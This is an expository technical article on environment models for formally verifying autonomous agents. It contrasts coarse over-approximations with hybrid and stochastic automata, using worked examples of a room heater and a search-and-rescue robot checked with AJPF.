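# Coarse over-approximations and detailed hybrid automata as environment models for verifying autonomous agents

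## Autonomous agents and models of the world around them

An autonomous system is a machine or program that decides for itself what to do and when. Examples include driverless cars, unmanned aircraft, satellites that hold a formation without a ground controller, and robots that inspect places too radioactive for people. A wrong decision can injure someone or wreck costly equipment, so engineers want stronger evidence than successful tests. Formal verification is one way to get it. The engineer states a property in mathematical logic and then shows, by proof or exhaustive computation, that the system has it.

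An autonomous system reacts to its surroundings, so any proof about its behaviour needs an environment model, which describes what those surroundings might do. The model can be very rough, little more than a list of possible sensor signals, or it can contain equations of motion and probabilities. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) uses a rough model, partly because of how engineers build these systems.

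### Agent, control and hardware

Satellites, robots and unmanned aircraft often have a similar internal structure, which *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, by Fisher, Dennis and Webster, draws as a stack of layers. The agent, at the top, makes the high-level decisions. Below it, continuous control measures the state of the machine and keeps correcting its motion. The hardware (sensors, motors, thrusters) and the physical world it touches are below that. In an unmanned aircraft, the agent chooses a destination and the autopilot flies there. The agent has nothing more to do until the destination changes or something goes wrong.

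Engineers can also write all of this as one large control program, and in the past they often did. Dennis and colleagues object that decision rules mixed with control equations are hard to read and reuse, and that it is hard to work out from them why the system acted as it did. Keeping the agent separate also lets engineers analyze it separately. Fisher and colleagues propose logic for the agent's decisions, mathematics and simulation for the control layer, and physical trials for the hardware.

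The layers work with different kinds of data. A control system stores a vehicle's position as real-valued coordinates, while the agent may need to know only whether the vehicle is close enough to where it should be. The agent therefore needs software to turn the numbers into discrete percepts, such as "in position" or "thruster broken". Dennis and colleagues use a separate component for this, the abstraction engine.

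Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025), in *Safe-ROS*, built a very small example for a four-wheeled robot meant for inspecting nuclear sites. The robot's lidar, a laser range finder, produces a stream of distances. A few lines of Java find the smallest and, if it is under 5 centimetres, send the percept "too_close", but not the distance itself, to an agent whose only task is to stop the robot.

### Beliefs, desires and intentions

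That agent is a BDI (beliefs, desires and intentions) agent. Its beliefs are its information about itself, other agents and its environment, and they may be incomplete or false. Its desires are its long-term goals, and its intentions are the goals it is currently pursuing. In the program, these terms from everyday psychology name data structures. A belief, for example, is a formula that the program can add to or delete from a list.

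The programmer supplies plans, which state what to do given certain goals and beliefs. In an example from Fisher and colleagues, an agent has the goal of eating and believes that it has money but no food. Its plan is to take on the goal of going to the shop, buy food there, take on the goal of going home, eat, and record the belief that it has eaten. Buying food is an action, which the agent hands to another part of the system. Getting to the shop is a goal, so the agent needs further plans for achieving it. The last step only adds a belief, and nothing in the plan checks whether the agent has eaten.

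A BDI agent repeatedly turns new percepts into beliefs, selects an intention and a plan for it, and carries out the next step. The inspection robot's agent has a single plan, which stops the robot when "too_close" arrives and then adds the belief "stopped".

### Checking every run

Testing samples a system's behaviour, whereas model checking covers all the behaviour that a model of the system allows. A model checker takes a finite-state model M and a property φ, and explores every run of M. If every run satisfies φ, we write M ⊨ φ. If some run does not, the checker returns it as a counterexample, which an engineer can replay to find the fault.

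Properties of runs need a vocabulary for time, and temporal logic supplies it with two main operators. The formula □p, "always p", means that p holds at every moment from now on. The formula ◇p, "eventually p", means that p holds at some moment, now or later. A safety property has the form □¬bad: the bad thing never happens. A liveness property has the form ◇good. The operators also combine, and the requirement on the inspection robot becomes

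□(too_close → ◇stopped)

or, in words, whenever the robot is too close to an obstacle, it eventually stops. The English requirement that Benjumea and colleagues started from was stricter. It asked for the robot to stop immediately, but their model checker cannot express explicit timing, so "eventually" had to stand in for it. A robot that stopped an hour later would satisfy the formula, a limitation they acknowledge.

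Ordinary model checking leaves a gap between M and the software that engineers install, because M is only a description of that software. Program model checking closes the gap by exploring the program itself. Java Pathfinder, for instance, runs a Java program on a modified virtual machine that marks each point where execution could continue in more than one way, and returns to those points until it has tried every branch. An extension, AJPF, does this for BDI agents and accepts properties about their beliefs. According to *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026), one benefit of using a BDI agent for a robot's executive decisions is that AJPF checks the exact code the agent will run, and does so before deployment, without slowing the agent in operation. The checking itself is typically much slower than ordinary model checking.

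Program model checking needs no model of the agent, but it still needs a model of everything else. The inspection robot's program does nothing until a percept arrives. In the laboratory, percepts come from a lidar in a room full of cones and barrels. A model checker could not use a physical room, because it must be able to return to an earlier point in the run and try the other branch. Benjumea and colleagues therefore replaced the lidar data with a random yes-or-no choice of whether a percept is present, and the checker explores both outcomes.

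Even this small environment model affects the proof. The printed code fragment makes the random choice for the percept "stopped", but "too_close" must also occur in some runs. If it never did, the formula would hold even for an agent with no plans, because an implication is true whenever its first half is false. A proof can therefore be meaningless if the environment model permits too little, while a model that permits too much can produce false alarms, which are violations that would never occur in the real world.

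### Hybrid automata

The detailed alternative writes the physics into the model. Its standard form is the hybrid automaton, a finite set of modes in which continuous quantities change according to equations. In the definition that Henzinger, in *The Theory of Hybrid Automata*, gives, it consists of:

- a finite set X = {x₁, …, xₙ} of real-valued variables, such as positions or speeds, with Ẋ for their rates of change and X′ for their values just after a switch of mode;
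- a finite set V of modes and a finite set E of switches that lead from one mode to another;
- for each mode v, an initial condition init(v), which fixes the values that a run may start with there;
- for each mode v, a flow condition flow(v), usually a set of differential equations, which relates Ẋ to X;
- for each mode v, an invariant inv(v), which the variables must satisfy as long as the automaton stays in v;
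- for each switch e, a jump condition jump(e), which relates X to X′ and so determines both when the switch is possible and what it does to the variables;
- for each switch, an event label, through which several automata can synchronise.

A state is a pair (v, x), where v is a mode and x gives a value for every variable. A run consists of time steps and jumps. In a time step, the automaton stays in v for some duration δ while the variables follow a smooth curve f from f(0) = x to f(δ) = x′ that satisfies flow(v) and inv(v) throughout. A jump takes no time and moves the automaton along a switch e to a new mode, provided that jump(e) holds for the old and new values and the new values satisfy the new mode's invariant.

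The automaton may leave mode v whenever a jump condition holds, and it must leave when its variables are about to violate the invariant inv(v). The definition does not specify which of the permitted moments it leaves at, or assign probabilities to them. If every variable is a clock that advances at rate 1, and the conditions only compare clocks with constants, the result is a timed automaton, one of the simplest kinds of hybrid automaton. In general, though, the variables take uncountably many values, so a tool cannot list the states one by one, and no algorithm can decide for every hybrid automaton whether a run ever reaches a given mode.

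A stochastic hybrid automaton puts probabilities where the plain one leaves things open. *Decisiveness of Stochastic Systems and its Application to Hybrid Models (Full Version)* (2020) defines one version as a tuple (H, μ, η, θ), where H is a hybrid system and the Greek letters are families of probability distributions. From a state s, a run first draws a delay τ from μₛ and lets the variables flow for that long, which leads to the state s + τ. It then draws a switch e from θ at s + τ, where only the switches possible at that point have positive probability. Finally it draws the new values of the variables from ηₑ. The probability that one such step ends in a set B of states is

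κ(s, B) = ∫ Σₑ θₛ₊τ(e) · Pr(e leads from s + τ into B) dμₛ(τ)

This is a sum over switches inside an integral over delays, and the probability on the right is an integral over the possible new values. Calculating two steps requires nesting one such expression inside another. This added complexity makes it possible to find how likely a bad state is, whereas a plain hybrid automaton shows only whether that state is reachable.

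Researchers use the term "stochastic hybrid automaton" for several constructions. Willemsen, Remke and Hurink (2026), in *Stochastic Hybrid Automata for Power Profile Modeling in Energy Systems*, distinguish two ways of scheduling jumps. Under composed scheduling the automaton draws one delay and then a jump, whereas under decomposed scheduling every event label has its own random timer and the first to expire determines the event. The continuous motion can also be random, as in Platzer's *Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems* (2012), whose models include stochastic differential equations. According to the survey *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2021), such systems are difficult to analyse because they mix discrete and continuous behaviour, involve uncertainty and, in some applications, have many dimensions.

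### Why Dennis and colleagues chose the coarse model

Dennis and colleagues write that neither a coarse nor a detailed abstraction "guarantees completely accurate analysis". A coarse abstraction risks being very far from the real system, while a detailed one leads to structures such as stochastic hybrid automata, which are often very hard to deal with. They choose a coarse abstraction that over-approximates the world by allowing any combination of the relevant percepts, including combinations that make no physical sense. A safety property that holds for all of these inputs also holds for the smaller set that really occurs.

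Part of their case is that hybrid automata are hard for tools to analyse. For each mode, a tool computes the values that the variables can reach before the next switch. These depend on the values at entry, which depend on the previous mode, so the tool often has to analyse the whole automaton at once and can reuse little of its work after a change. Complicated decisions make analysis harder still, because tools for linear hybrid automata, the class that verifiers use most, accept only conditions that join linear inequalities with "and". A programmer who needs more complex logic must split one decision across a chain of modes with identical physics, and these tools perform poorly with many modes.

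People who verify hybrid automata often replace complex decision-making with a free choice among all its possible outcomes, and accept false alarms from choices that the real agent would have ruled out. Dennis and colleagues keep the decision-making in full and abstract from the continuous motion, and they call their approach the complement of this one.

Their preference follows from what they want to prove, which is that the agent never deliberately chooses something it believes to be unsafe, whatever percepts it receives. This property concerns the agent's decisions, not the behaviour of the whole physical system. Fisher and colleagues defend this target by comparing the agent to a human pilot. Aircraft certifiers usually assume that a pilot with the right information will act to keep the aircraft safe, and do not examine the pilot's reasoning further. Engineers can inspect an agent's reasoning,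 so they can verify this instead of assuming it. They can also tell whether a machine that caused harm had wrong beliefs or acted despite correct ones.

Fisher and colleagues separate the question of whether an agent chooses correctly given its beliefs from the question of whether those beliefs are accurate, and they claim to settle only the first. A verified agent could therefore still cause a collision if it wrongly believed that the way was clear. To draw any conclusion about the world itself, an engineer has to add assumptions about the environment, for example that the wheels stop whenever the agent orders a stop. Dennis and colleagues count it as an advantage that these assumptions are then explicit logical statements, because in a detailed executable model even the modellers may overlook them.

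Modelling the world remains difficult. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, the report of a workshop in which Dennis and Fisher took part, list an unpredictable physical environment among the main challenges of verification. They favour different techniques for different subsystems, but regard how to combine the results into one argument as an open question. The inspection robot illustrates the difficulty on a small scale. In physical tests, it stopped every time an obstacle came within the threshold, as the verified plan required, but Benjumea and colleagues caution that stopping does not guarantee a safe state, since the robot may come to rest beside a hazard.

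## A room heater modelled in three ways

A thermostat makes about the simplest decision an agent can make, and the physics around it can be written on one line. This section therefore uses a heated room as its example and models it in three ways, as a hybrid automaton, a coarse model and a stochastic model, all small enough to check by hand. The room is invented, but its equations come from the thermostat that Henzinger uses as a first example of a hybrid automaton.

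The outside temperature is 0 °C. Let x be the room temperature in degrees Celsius, with time measured in hours. With the heater off, ẋ = −0.1x. With it on, ẋ = 5 − 0.1x, so if the heater stayed on, the room would approach 50 °C, where heat gain and loss balance. The thermostat switches the heater on at 19 °C and off at 21 °C, and the room should stay between 18 °C and 22 °C.

### The hybrid automaton

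The automaton has one variable, x, and two modes, Off and On, with the flow conditions just given. A run may start in either mode with x between 19 and 21. The invariant of Off is x ≥ 19 and that of On is x ≤ 21. The switch from Off to On has the jump condition x = 19 and the event label "cold", while the switch back has x = 21 and "hot", and neither changes the temperature. Each invariant runs out exactly where the jump becomes possible, so the heater switches at 19 and 21 and nowhere else. (Henzinger's thermostat is looser: its heater may come on anywhere below 19 and must do so by 18.)

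From a temperature x₀, the room follows x₀e^(−0.1t) with the heater off and 50 − (50 − x₀)e^(−0.1t) with it on. Cooling from 21 to 19 therefore takes

t = 10 ln(21/19) ≈ 1.00 hours,

and heating from 19 back to 21, where 50 − 31e^(−0.1t) = 21, takes

t = 10 ln(31/29) ≈ 0.67 hours.

The easiest way to prove that the room stays in the safe band is to prove the stronger claim that 19 ≤ x ≤ 21 in every state of every run. The initial states satisfy this. In Off, the temperature falls, so it cannot rise above 21, and when it reaches 19 the invariant forces the jump to On. In On, as long as x is at most 21, ẋ is at least 5 − 2.1 = 2.9, so the temperature rises. It therefore cannot fall below 19, and at 21 the heater switches off. Jumps do not change x. Every step preserves the claim, so the temperature always stays at least one degree inside the limits of the safe band.

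An engineer can also use the equations to test whether a sensor is fast enough. If "cold" comes late, the room keeps cooling from 19 and reaches 18 after 10 ln(19/18) ≈ 0.54 hours, or 32 minutes. If "hot" comes late, the room reaches 22 after 10 ln(29/28) ≈ 0.35 hours, or 21 minutes.

### The coarse model

The coarse model treats the room only as a source of signals. When the agent receives "cold", it replaces its old belief with the belief that the room is cold and switches the heater on. When it receives "hot", it comes to believe that the room is hot and switches the heater off. Each of these plans runs as one indivisible step. The environment may send "cold", "hot" or nothing at any step, regardless of what it sent before and whether the heater is on. The model represents the temperature only as a label (below the band, inside it or above it), which starts at "inside" and which the environment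 may also change arbitrarily.

The agent starts with its belief and its heater in agreement, so the model has two possible situations for the agent and three labels for the room, six states in all. In none of them does the agent heat while believing that the room is hot:

□¬(heating ∧ believes hot)

The plan that adds the belief "hot" also switches the heater off, and the only plan that switches it on removes that belief. If the agent had recorded the belief first and switched the heater off one step later, the checker would have reported a violation between the two steps. The proof uses no facts about the room, so it holds for a draughty room, a night at −20 °C and a sensor that sends signals at random. With such a sensor, however, the agent might well heat a room that is actually too hot.

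A checker cannot use the same model to prove that the room stays in the band. It would return a counterexample in which "hot" arrives, the agent switches the heater off, no further signal comes, and the label changes to "below". Under the equations, the temperature would take 10 ln(21/18) ≈ 1.54 hours to fall from 21 to 18, and "cold" would arrive after 1.00 hours. The counterexample is therefore a false alarm for this room, though it could occur in a room with a dead sensor.

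Nor can the coarse model prove that every spell of heating ends, because the environment may go on sending "cold" for ever. An environmental assumption repairs this. Suppose that heating eventually puts an end to "cold", in the sense that "hot" arrives:

□(heating → ◇hot)

Model checking the agent gives □(hot → ¬heating), and the two formulas together imply □(heating → ◇¬heating). Dennis and colleagues use explicit assumptions in this way. If we also assume that an unheated room eventually sends "cold", we can prove that the heater keeps going on and off forever.

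The assumption still does not guarantee that the temperature stays in the band, because "eventually" sets no deadline. After ten hours of heating from 19 °C, the room would be at 50 − 31e⁻¹ ≈ 38.6 °C, and a "hot" signal that arrived only then would still satisfy the assumption. To prove that the temperature stays in the band, one has to assume that the room warms while the heater is on, cools while it is off, and that the right signal always arrives before the temperature leaves the band. The conclusion then follows immediately, since this stronger assumption already contains most of it. One can justify the stronger assumption with the hybrid automaton but not with the coarse model.

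### The stochastic model

If the heater can also break permanently, at a rate of 0.001 per hour whether it is on or off, the automaton gains a third mode, Failed, which it never leaves and in which ẋ = −0.1x. The time T until failure is exponentially distributed, so the probability of a failure within t hours is 1 − e^(−0.001t). We want to know how likely the room is to drop below 18 within 24 hours.

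Until the heater fails, the earlier proof keeps the temperature between 19 and 21. From there the room needs between 0.54 and 1.54 hours to cool to 18. It is therefore certain to get too cold within the day if the heater fails before 24 − 1.54 = 22.46 hours, and certain not to if the heater lasts beyond 24 − 0.54 = 23.46 hours. The probability p lies between the chances of those two failures:

1 − e^(−0.02246) ≈ 2.22% ≤ p ≤ 1 − e^(−0.02346) ≈ 2.32%

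Knowing the starting state narrows this to one figure. If the room starts at 21 with the heater off, only failures before about 22.98 hours matter, and p is about 2.27%. Larger models rarely allow such a formula, so engineers often estimate the probability from many random simulations.

A coarser argument bounds p without cooling times. Only a failure can bring the room below 18, so p is at most the chance of a failure within the day, which is 1 − e^(−0.024) ≈ 2.37%. That premise must either come from the proof about the hybrid automaton or be assumed. The argument gives no lower bound above zero, because it does not exclude a room that stays warm after its heater breaks.

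Fränzle, Hahn and colleagues (2011), in *Measurability and Safety Verification for Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, prove a general result of this kind for automata whose jumps have random outcomes. They divide a continuous distribution into finitely many pieces, keep the probability of each piece, and allow any value within a piece. The highest probability of reaching an unsafe state is at least as high in the resulting coarser automaton as in the original, so if it is acceptably low in the coarser automaton, it is also acceptably low in the original.

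The coarse bound may be looser than necessary. Over a whole day, the two upper bounds nearly agree because the cooling time is short compared with 24 hours. Over the first half hour, the coarse bound is still 0.05%, but the detailed model gives a probability of exactly zero because even from 19 degrees the room takes 32 minutes to cool to 18.

*Exact and Approximate Abstraction for Classes of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (Sproston, 2014) analyses a larger thermostat model, where the gap is bigger. The temperature sensor fails with probability 1/10 whenever the heater is due to come on, and the room can then overheat until the system shuts down. One version of the model lets the temperature rise at any rate between 1 and 6. The other draws the rate from a bell curve cut off at those limits, which Sproston approximates with three intervals. Sproston converts both versions to finite models with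 136,112 states. The first version gives a range for the probability of a shutdown that contains the range from the second and is often much wider.

### Why a coarse proof transfers

The proof that the agent never heats while believing the room is hot covered six states. The hybrid automaton has uncountably many states, but the claim also holds there because each of the automaton's steps has a matching step in the coarse model. Formally, this correspondence is a simulation relation.

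Take a detailed system M and a coarse system M̂, each with initial states and steps from state to state. Every state has observations, the facts that a property may mention. For the heater these are whether it is on, what the agent believes and where the temperature lies relative to the band. A relation ~ between the states of M and those of M̂ is a simulation relation if:

1. related states have the same observations;
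2. every initial state of M is related to some initial state of M̂;
3. whenever s ~ ŝ and M has a step s → s′, M̂ has a step ŝ → ŝ′ with s′ ~ ŝ′.

M̂ may have any number of extra steps. By the transfer theorem, if such a relation exists and every run of M̂ has a property φ that mentions only the shared observations, then every run of M also has φ.

For the proof, take any run s₀, s₁, s₂, … of M. Condition 2 gives an initial state ŝ₀ of M̂ with s₀ ~ ŝ₀. Suppose M̂ has a matching run up to ŝₙ, with sₙ ~ ŝₙ. Since M has the step sₙ → sₙ₊₁, condition 3 gives a step ŝₙ → ŝₙ₊₁ with sₙ₊₁ ~ ŝₙ₊₁. By induction, M̂ has a run that matches the run of M at every position, and by condition 1 both runs produce the same sequence of observations. The coarse run satisfies φ, and φ depends only on that sequence, so the detailed run satisfies φ too.

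For the heater, the relation pairs each state (On, x) with the coarse state in which the agent believes "cold", the heater is on and the label fits x. It pairs each state (Off, x) with the coarse state in which the agent believes "hot", the heater is off and the label fits x. When time passes in the automaton, the coarse model sends no signal and adjusts the label. When the automaton jumps, the coarse model sends the corresponding signal. This argument does not use the constants 5 and −0.1, so the relation also works for rooms with other constants. It works for the broken heater too, provided "heating" means that the agent has switched it on.

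Clarke, Grumberg and Long (1994), in *Model Checking and Abstraction*, prove the theorem for finite programs where a function maps each detailed state to one coarse state. Their proof is by induction over the formula and covers a richer logic, in which phrases such as "on every run from here" may occur inside other formulas. They derive the coarse model directly from the program text, without first building the detailed one, and in this way verify a processor circuit with more than 10¹³⁰⁰ reachable states.

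The theorem relates two mathematical objects, so an engineer who applies it to a real room has to assume that the coarse model can reproduce whatever the room, sensor and agent do. This assumption is more plausible for a model that allows any signal at any time than for one that fixes a rate of cooling.

*Discrete Abstractions of Hybrid Systems* (2000) surveys classes of hybrid systems for which a purely discrete model preserves every property that temporal logic can define. These classes restrict either the continuous motion, as timed automata do, or the discrete switches. The heater has such a model with four states: off and above 19, off at 19, on and below 21, and on at 21. The model leaves out how long anything takes. Few systems can be simplified this much, however. Clarke and his co-authors report that in their experience an exact abstraction generally allows very little simplification.

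### What does not transfer

The theorem does not apply to a property that fails in the coarse model. The run that violates it may be one of the extra runs, as in the heater's false alarm, or it may be real, and we can tell which only by examining the detailed system more closely.

Claims that some run exists do not transfer either, because the coarse model has extra runs that can satisfy them. For example, the coarse heater can stay on for five hours at a stretch, whereas the one in the equations never stays on for more than 0.67 hours. The absence of deadlock is a claim of this type. It says that every reachable state has some next step, and an extra step in the coarse model can hide a real dead end. *Model Checking and Abstraction* recommends proving the stronger property that the system does make progress. In a footnote, one of its three authors adds that they prefer "systems that will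 do something useful to those that might" anyway.

Liveness properties would transfer, but coarse models often fail to satisfy them. *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2000) gives an example. A traffic light goes from red to green to yellow and back to red, so it keeps returning to red. Merging green and yellow into a single state, "go", turns the step from green to yellow into a loop from "go" to itself. The merged model can take that loop forever and never return to red.

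Even the hybrid automaton has this problem. Starting from 21, a run could consist of time steps of a half, a quarter, an eighth of an hour and so on. Their sum never exceeds one hour, and the room needs 1.0008 hours to reach 19, so the heater would never come on. Henzinger excludes such runs by requiring total time to grow without bound, and needs no other liveness assumption. The coarse heater has no clock, so the assumption about "hot" has to exclude the runs in which the heater never comes on.

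A model can also satisfy a property because it gets stuck. Suppose we delete the switch from Off to On but keep the invariant x ≥ 19. The room reaches 19 after at most an hour in Off, and then no jump is possible and the invariant rules out further cooling. The temperature never drops below 18, but only because time cannot advance in the model. Henzinger calls an automaton nonzeno if it cannot prevent time from advancing, and remarks that only nonzeno designs can be built. A coarse model that gets stuck where the real system continues violates condition 3, so it is not an over-approximation.

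A property can be too easy to satisfy even when nothing gets stuck. When Clarke, Grumberg and Long verified a circuit that multiplies 16-bit numbers, their first specification required either the right product or an overflow signal, so a circuit that always signalled overflow would have passed. They ruled this out with a second abstraction, which kept only the number of binary digits in each value.

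Claims about the next step transfer under the theorem as stated, because condition 3 matches steps one to one, but they may not transfer when the coarse model compresses time, as many do. If the coarse heater had no silent steps and alternated between "cold" and "hot", it would satisfy "if the heater is on now, it is off in the next state". In the hybrid automaton, the same 40 minutes of heating can be one time step or forty, so the heater may still be on in the next state. Alur, Dang and Ivančić use this freedom to divide time differently in *Counter-Example Guided Predicate Abstraction of Hybrid Systems*. Their tool searches only for counterexamples that never have two stretches of continuous motion in a row, since two such stretches amount to one longer stretch.

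### From a false alarm to a finer model

A false alarm shows where a coarse model needs more detail. Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, the procedure in the paper with the traffic light, uses this to refine the model automatically:

1. Build a coarse over-approximation and check the property. If it holds, the transfer theorem applies and the work is done.
2. Otherwise, replay the counterexample in the detailed system. Start with all the detailed initial states that its first coarse state covers, find which states in the second coarse state they can reach, and continue. If some detailed run gets to the end, the violation is real.
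3. If the replay runs out of states, the alarm is false. Split a coarse state at the point of failure so that this counterexample disappears, and return to step 1.

For the traffic light, the split separates green from yellow, which removes the loop. There are usually many ways to split, and Clarke and colleagues prove that finding the one that gives the smallest model is NP-hard, so they use a faster method whose splits are good but not always optimal. They tried the procedure on a Fujitsu circuit design with about 10,000 lines of code, which two existing model checkers had failed to verify, and found a subtle error after three refinements.

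In a hybrid system, the replay must follow whole sets of starting values through differential equations. Clarke, Fehnker and colleagues use two repairs in *Abstraction and Counterexample-Guided Refinement in Model Checking of Hybrid Systems*. If the replay reaches only part of a coarse state, they split off that part from the rest. If the replay reaches none of the state, they delete the step into it.

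The coarse heater model can be refined just by deleting steps. Its first false alarm uses a step from "off, inside the band" to "off, below the band". In the hybrid automaton, "off, inside the band" covers temperatures from 19 to 22, and cooling from there stops at 19. The room therefore cannot fall below 18, and the step is deleted. The equations also rule out the seven other steps that lead out of the band, counting both modes, both sides of the band and steps on which the heater switches. After eight rounds, the coarse model is precise enough to prove that the room stays between 18 and 22. It still allows the signals to arrive at any moment while the room is inside the band, because no counterexample required a stricter rule.

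For finite programs, and properties whose counterexamples are single paths or loops, the procedure always ends with a proof or a real violation. For hybrid systems it may never end, because there may be no finite model fine enough to settle the question. Tools also have to approximate the sets of reachable values, usually with larger sets that contain them. Replaying a counterexample with these larger sets may fail to expose a false alarm, but a verdict of "safe" is still correct.

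Alur and colleagues refine the model by adding inequalities instead of splitting states one at a time. When a replay fails, they look for linear inequalities that separate the values the system can actually reach from those that would allow the next step. The tool then distinguishes states on either side of each new boundary throughout the model. They tried this on a timing protocol, a thermostat and an adaptive cruise controller, and in each case the tool used the false alarms to find inequalities needed for the safety proof.

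## A search-and-rescue robot given every possible sensor reading

Dennis and colleagues send sensor readings to a working program at arbitrary moments, just as the coarse heater model sent "hot" and "cold" to its agent. Their first example is a simplified version of RoboCup Rescue, a widely used test scenario for mobile robots. An earthquake has brought down some buildings, and a robot searches the rubble for a buried person. The area is a three-by-three grid, and the robot's sensor detects the person only when they are in the same square.

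### The program

Dennis and colleagues wrote the agent in Gwendolen, a BDI language. A Gwendolen plan has a trigger, a guard that lists the beliefs the agent must or must not have, and a series of steps. The robot has one goal, which is to believe that it can leave, and it keeps trying its plans for that goal until it does:

- If the robot has no recorded position and some square is unchecked, it records that square as its position and drives there.
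- If it has a position, does not believe that a person is there and has unchecked squares left, it marks the current square as empty, records an unchecked one as its new position and drives there.
- If it sees nobody and has no unchecked squares left, it marks the current square as empty and deletes its position.
- If it believes that a person is in its square, it adds the belief "found".
- If it believes that the whole area is empty, it adds the belief that it can leave.

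Two rules let the agent derive further beliefs. A square is unchecked if the robot is not in it and believes neither that it is empty nor that it contains a person. The area is empty if the robot believes that every square is empty. Gwendolen uses the closed-world assumption, so the agent does not believe anything it cannot derive. If the sensor reports nothing, the robot carries on as if nobody were there. Adding "found" triggers another plan, which sends the square's coordinates to a second robot.

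### Branching on the sensor

To build the environment model, one searches the program for beliefs that only the outside world can supply. The only such belief in this program is that the robot sees a person. Each time the agent requests percepts, the environment model randomly supplies or withholds this one. The AJPF model checker explores both outcomes every time, so their probabilities don't affect the verification result.

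This model does not represent a buried person, and driving to another square does not affect the sensor readings. The robot may see someone in the first square, see no one in any square, or see someone and lose sight of them at the next reading. If the agent asked for percepts once per square and always visited the squares in the same order, AJPF would have to explore ten cases, one for a first sighting in each of the nine squares and one for no sighting.

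AJPF's property language adds five operators to temporal logic. For an agent a and a fact f:

- Bₐ f means that f follows from a's beliefs;
- Gₐ f means that f is one of a's goals;
- Iₐ f means that f is a goal for which a has already selected a plan;
- Aₐ f means that the last action to change the environment was f, and that a took it;
- P(f) means that the percept f is true in the environment.

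Formulas combine these with "not", "or" and temporal operators, from which one can define □ and ◇. The language has no quantifiers, so a claim about every square has to list all nine. The fact f must be a single item such as "the robot is at (0,1)", with no "not" or "eventually".

With s for the searching robot, AJPF verified that

□(Bₛ can_leave → (Bₛ found ∨ Bₛ area_empty))

If the robot believes it can leave, it believes either that it has found the person or that the area is empty. AJPF also verified a coverage property:

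□¬Bₛ human → (◇Bₛ at(0,0) ∧ ◇Bₛ at(0,1) ∧ … ∧ ◇Bₛ at(2,2))

If the robot never believes it sees a person, then for each of the nine squares, it eventually believes it is in that square. The □ applies only to the left-hand side of the implication. If it covered the whole implication, the robot would have to visit all nine squares again after every moment without a sighting.

The coverage property is a liveness property, but unlike the heater, the robot needs no outside signal to satisfy it. The robot records its own position as it moves, so the environment cannot prevent it from believing that it has been everywhere.

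### From belief to fact

Neither result establishes that the robot finds anyone. Dennis and colleagues get there by adding three assumptions about the world:

1. Correct sensors: at every moment, the robot believes that it sees a person if and only if the two are in the same square.
2. Correct movement: at every moment and for every square, the robot believes that it is in that square if and only if it is.
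3. A stationary person: there is a square in which the person always is.

The robot has found the person when it is in the same square as them and believes that it sees them. The three assumptions and the coverage property together imply that the robot eventually finds the person.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the robot never believes it sees a person. By the coverage property, it at some point believes it is in the person's square, and by correct movement it really is there. The person is there too, because they never move. By correct sensors, the robot then believes it sees a person, which contradicts the supposition. So the robot does at some point believe it sees a person, and by correct sensors the two are then in the same square.

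Dennis and colleagues also gave the problem to the Logics Workbench, an online theorem prover, which proved it automatically for the three-by-three grid. They had to turn each fact about each square into a separate proposition, 28 in all.

The proof fails without the third assumption. Suppose the person is in the last square on the robot's route. The robot checks the first square and drives on, and the person then crawls into that square. The robot visits every other square, with perfect sensors and motors, but never meets the person, so it believes the area is empty and leaves. Both properties that AJPF verified are true of this run.

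The second assumption, correct movement, conflicts with the program. Two of the robot's plans record the new position before they start the motors, so during each drive the robot believes it is in a square it has not reached. Taken literally, the assumption is false whenever the robot moves, and the theorem then implies nothing about the robot. In practice, if the drive command returned control to the agent before the robot arrived, this order could also lead the agent to mark the next square as empty without having looked there. AJPF would not detect the error, because its model represents position only as a belief.

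An engineer could make the program wait for a position sensor before it records the move. The environment model would then have to supply that percept at random too, so in some runs the percept would never come and the robot would wait forever. The coverage property would therefore need the further assumption that the robot eventually reaches any place it drives to.

### Two robots checked separately

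The second robot lifts rubble. When the searcher reports a person, the lifter should go to the square and free them. From the lifter's point of view the searcher is part of the environment, so Dennis and colleagues supply messages at random, just like percepts. The lifter has to cope with a report about any square at any time, even if the searcher has found nobody. Checking each robot alone, and writing l for the lifter, they establish (slightly simplified):

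□(Bₛ found → ◇Bₛ sent)

□(Bₗ received → ◇Bₗ free)

If the searcher believes that it has found the person, it eventually believes that it has sent the message. If the lifter believes that it has received the message, it eventually believes that the person is free. The assumption that messages arrive joins the two results:

□(Bₛ sent → ◇Bₗ received)

Chaining the three formulas gives □(Bₛ found → ◇Bₗ free). The Logics Workbench proved this step too. Neither robot's result depends on the other's, so the argument is not circular.

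Running AJPF on both robots together instead could produce as many joint states as the product of their individual state counts. With 1,000 states each, that is up to a million joint states, compared with 2,000 states for two separate checks. The same concern applies to the size of a single agent. Fisher told Muehlhauser (2014), in the interview *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems*, that high-level rules stay fairly transparent as their number grows but that the proof methods do not scale so well. The aim is therefore to keep the agent as small as possible.

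The result for the lifter depends on how it decides that the person is free. In the version above, the lifter infers this from having moved some rubble. Dennis and colleagues also wrote a more careful lifter, which keeps lifting until its sensors report that the area is clear. AJPF cannot prove that this lifter ever believes the person is free, because random percepts may never include that report. It can prove only that if the lifter believes a person is at some position, it eventually either intends to free them or believes they are free. Proving the stronger conclusion requires the assumption that whenever the lifter intends to free the person, it eventually believes the rubble is clear.

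The theorem about the careless lifter is stronger because it needs no assumption about the sensors, which that lifter does not check before declaring success. An engineer who compared the two designs only by what AJPF can prove about the lifter's beliefs would wrongly choose the careless one.

### What a guarantee about beliefs is worth

Dennis and colleagues describe their method as a change in what one verifies. In place of □¬bad, a claim about the world, they put □B¬bad, which they explain in words as the agent never believing that something bad happens. Those words fit a different formula, □¬B bad. The two need different assumptions before they imply anything about the world:

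| Property | In words | Assumption needed to conclude □¬bad |
|---|---|---|
| □B¬bad | The agent always believes that nothing bad is happening | □(B¬bad → ¬bad): this belief is never false |
| □¬B bad | The agent never believes that something bad is happening | □(bad → B bad): the agent notices everything bad |

If an agent with consistent beliefs always believes that nothing bad is happening (□B¬bad), then it never believes that something bad is happening (□¬B bad), but the converse doesn't hold. A robot that can't detect danger never believes it is in danger, so it satisfies □¬B danger in every run, even when it drives off a ledge. Adding a working danger sensor makes the robot worse by this formula alone, because the environment model then has to supply "danger" at random, and the property fails in any run where the robot receives that percept and believes it.

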